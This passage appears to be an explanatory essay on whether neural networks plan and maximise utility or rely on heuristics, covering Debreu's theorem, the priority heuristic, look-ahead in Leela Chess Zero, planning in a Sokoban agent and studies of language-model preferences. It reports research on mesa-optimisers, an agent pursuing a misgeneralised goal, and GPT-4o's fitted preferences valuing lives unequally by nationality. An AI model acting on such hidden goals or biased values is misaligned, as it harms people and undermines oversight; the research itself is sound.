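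Gigerenzer and colleagues use the driver's rule to show that institutions sometimes rule out trade-offs on purpose, to make behaviour safe and predictable. In the debate about AI risk, the driver's rule and BagNet would both count as heuristic because neither involves planning. A psychologist who associates heuristics with refusing trade-offs would instead group the driver with the route planner. So the evidence that networks combine many cues does not contradict the claim that they are heuristic in the sense that they do not plan.

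### Which rules have a utility function?

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the chooser prefers. The weighted additive rule's total is a utility function, so anyone who uses the rule maximises utility. This is a weak sense of maximising, and take-the-best also satisfies it when the cues are yes/no, because a weighted sum makes the same choices if its weights fall steeply enough from one cue to the next. Any ranking of finitely many options has a utility function, because one can number the options from worst to best.

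When attributes are continuous, however, no utility function can represent strict priority, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Suppose a buyer always prefers the safer car and considers comfort only when two cars are equally safe, and that safety and comfort can each take any value from 0 to 1. At each level of safety, the most comfortable car would need a higher utility than the least comfortable one, and the gap between the two utilities would contain at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers). These gaps can't overlap, because the buyer prefers even the least comfortable car at a higher level of safety to the most comfortable car at a lower one. Each level of safety would therefore need its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

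The buyer can still pick the best car from any finite list, and a utility function can represent the buyer's preferences if the attributes come in steps. For example, if safety and comfort are whole numbers from 0 to 999, then 1,000 × safety + comfort is a utility function. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so Debreu's result does not rule out a utility function for a program.

Thresholds cause a more practical problem. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people who ignore small differences can end up with preferences that go round in a circle. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a rule for choosing between gambles, the priority heuristic, that can do this. It first compares the smallest amounts one could win. If they are close, it compares the chances of getting that smallest amount, and if those differ by no more than 10 percentage points, it picks the gamble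 with the largest possible win. Here is a variant of their example:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning it | Chance of winning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.00 | 49% | 51% |
| B | $2.50 | 55% | 45% |
| C | $2.00 | 60% | 40% |

The smallest amount is zero for all three. A and B differ by 6 percentage points in the chance of winning nothing, which is too little to count, so the rule picks A for its larger prize. B and C differ by 5 points, so it picks B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 11 points, so it picks C for its better odds. The rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits these choices, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself.

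A common objection to such cycles is that someone could pay a cent for each swap and end up with the gamble they started with. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that these cycles are not irrational, because human senses also rely on thresholds and work well despite occasional inconsistencies.

A rule that scores every option separately can't produce a cycle, however many cues it uses. But many networks read all the options together, so an option's score can depend on the others. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. The tasks included matching customers' messages to banking requests. Adding a third option shifted the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, even when the new option got almost no probability. With 255 options, the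 typical shift was about 1 in log-odds, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option nearly removed the effect but lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. These were classification tasks with right answers, so the study did not measure Jev's preferences. But it shows that a network can weigh a lot of evidence without giving each option a fixed score.

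Even where a utility function exists, it may reveal little. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can describe any system, even a brick, as maximising an objective that is 1 if it behaves as it actually does and 0 otherwise. "Maximising" helps predict what an AI system will do in a new situation only if it means more than choosing the highest score. It could mean planning towards outcomes or pursuing one goal across many situations. Researchers have studied planning mainly in networks that play games, and the pursuit of one goal mainly in language models.

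### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) thought an ordinary network could probably learn to play chess well only if it learned something like a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such a search in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a network with a separate search program. They used only the network, which suggests a move after a single forward pass and still plays at a high level.

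The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. Leela stores information separately for each square of the board, so they could replace what it had stored for one square with information from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where White's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In one layer, it cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13% on average. A simple classifier could also predict that second move from Leela's internal state with 92% accuracy.

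Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, which limits what one can conclude from their results. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that look-ahead depends heavily on the position, but that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. Considering more than one line matters because a search has to compare alternatives, whereas representing one good line could just be elaborate pattern recognition.

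Look-ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Look-ahead appeared to be working normally in these puzzles. Most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replaced it with a quieter move. In 97% of cases, another of Leela's outputs, which predicts who will win, rated the position after the right move more highly than the position after the move Leela chose.

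When the researchers adjusted Leela's internal state so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 more but made it fail 129 it had previously solved. A preference for safe play therefore helps in some positions and can outweigh look-ahead in others. Planning seems to be one of several contributions to a total, much as single neurons are in a language model's arithmetic. Leela both plans and uses heuristics, and it trades them off against each other.

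### A planner that takes the first path it finds

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them.

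The network met all three conditions. Simple classifiers could decode from its internal state which way it planned to push each box. The researchers watched it form a short route, find the route blocked and replace it with a longer one. They could also make the agent follow a different route by altering the plan inside the network.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths for the same box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Erasing the network's memory in 37 randomly chosen channels that store paths reduced the share of puzzles it solved by 41.3%, while erasing it in the 37 channels that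 do not store paths reduced that share by 10.5%.

The network's goal differs slightly from its training objective. Training penalised every step, but the network does not appear to represent path length. It takes whichever path connects to the target first. This is usually the shorter one, but the researchers were able to make it take the longer of two paths. This resembles satisficing, so a network can plan ahead and still use a frugal rule to choose among its plans.

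Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, but they say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal. The Sokoban network was trained on one game, so its planning is not evidence that networks pursue one goal across different kinds of situation.

### Do language models have one set of preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of preferring x to y is

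P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model prefers x 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities matched the choices of larger models more closely. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

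A strict priority rule without thresholds would produce no cycles, so the low rate of cycles is not evidence of trade-offs. Better evidence comes from questions that varied quantities, where GPT-4o's choices implied that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and suggest that larger models increasingly use them to guide decisions.

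Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the outcomes, used another model to write three better and three worse versions of each, and compared all seven versions with the same 30 alternatives. A model passed a comparison if the outcome's win rate never fell as the outcome improved. GPT-5.4 passed only 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions. The test is strict, since one changed answer in 20 is enough to fail it, but the results don't support the idea that larger models are always more coherent.

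Numerical answers can also be inconsistent with one another. If a person would pay $30 for one pair of headphones and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the cheaper pair for the better one. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models for judgments like these about other people's preferences and found that no single utility function could reproduce them accurately. A model might be inconsistent about other people's preferences and still have consistent preferences of its own, but the finding is a reason not to assume that its judgments come from one underlying scale.

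Another criticism is that preferences may depend on what the model is being used for. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues treat leftover inconsistencies as random variation. Suppose a model always prefers x as a coding assistant and always prefers y as a medical one. Pooling its choices from both roles would wrongly make it look indifferent between x and y. Shard theory describes this kind of context-triggered behaviour.

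### A ranking that does not motivate

Consistent preferences would be more worrying if a model acted to bring about the outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices correctly. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Each model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

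Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when directly asked to make an effort they produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something clearly harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written when no outcome was on offer. Training may have taught them not to help such causes, and they could follow that rule without weighing outcomes on a common scale.

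The experiment covers only the quality of short pieces of writing, and the models may not have believed the sponsor existed. But it shows that a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still not work harder for the ones it ranks highly.

### What trade-offs imply about maximising

If a network scores each option separately and always picks the highest score, it maximises utility in the thin sense that a utility function describes its choices. This is true whether the network relies on one cue or combines thousands, so a lack of frugality is no further evidence that a network maximises in this sense.

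The number of features a network adds up in its last layer doesn't show whether it plans, either. Two chess networks could add up the same number of features, including "this move leads to checkmate", but one might compute that feature by looking ahead and the other by recognising a familiar pattern. To find out which a network does, an experimenter could change what a move leads to while keeping the pattern the same, and see whether the network's choice changes.

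Frugality does not make a network safe either. The agent that learned to seek red objects uses only colour to decide where to go, but it could still plan a route through any maze and pursue the same wrong goal in each one. An image classifier that weighs thousands of features makes far more trade-offs without planning or pursuing a goal.
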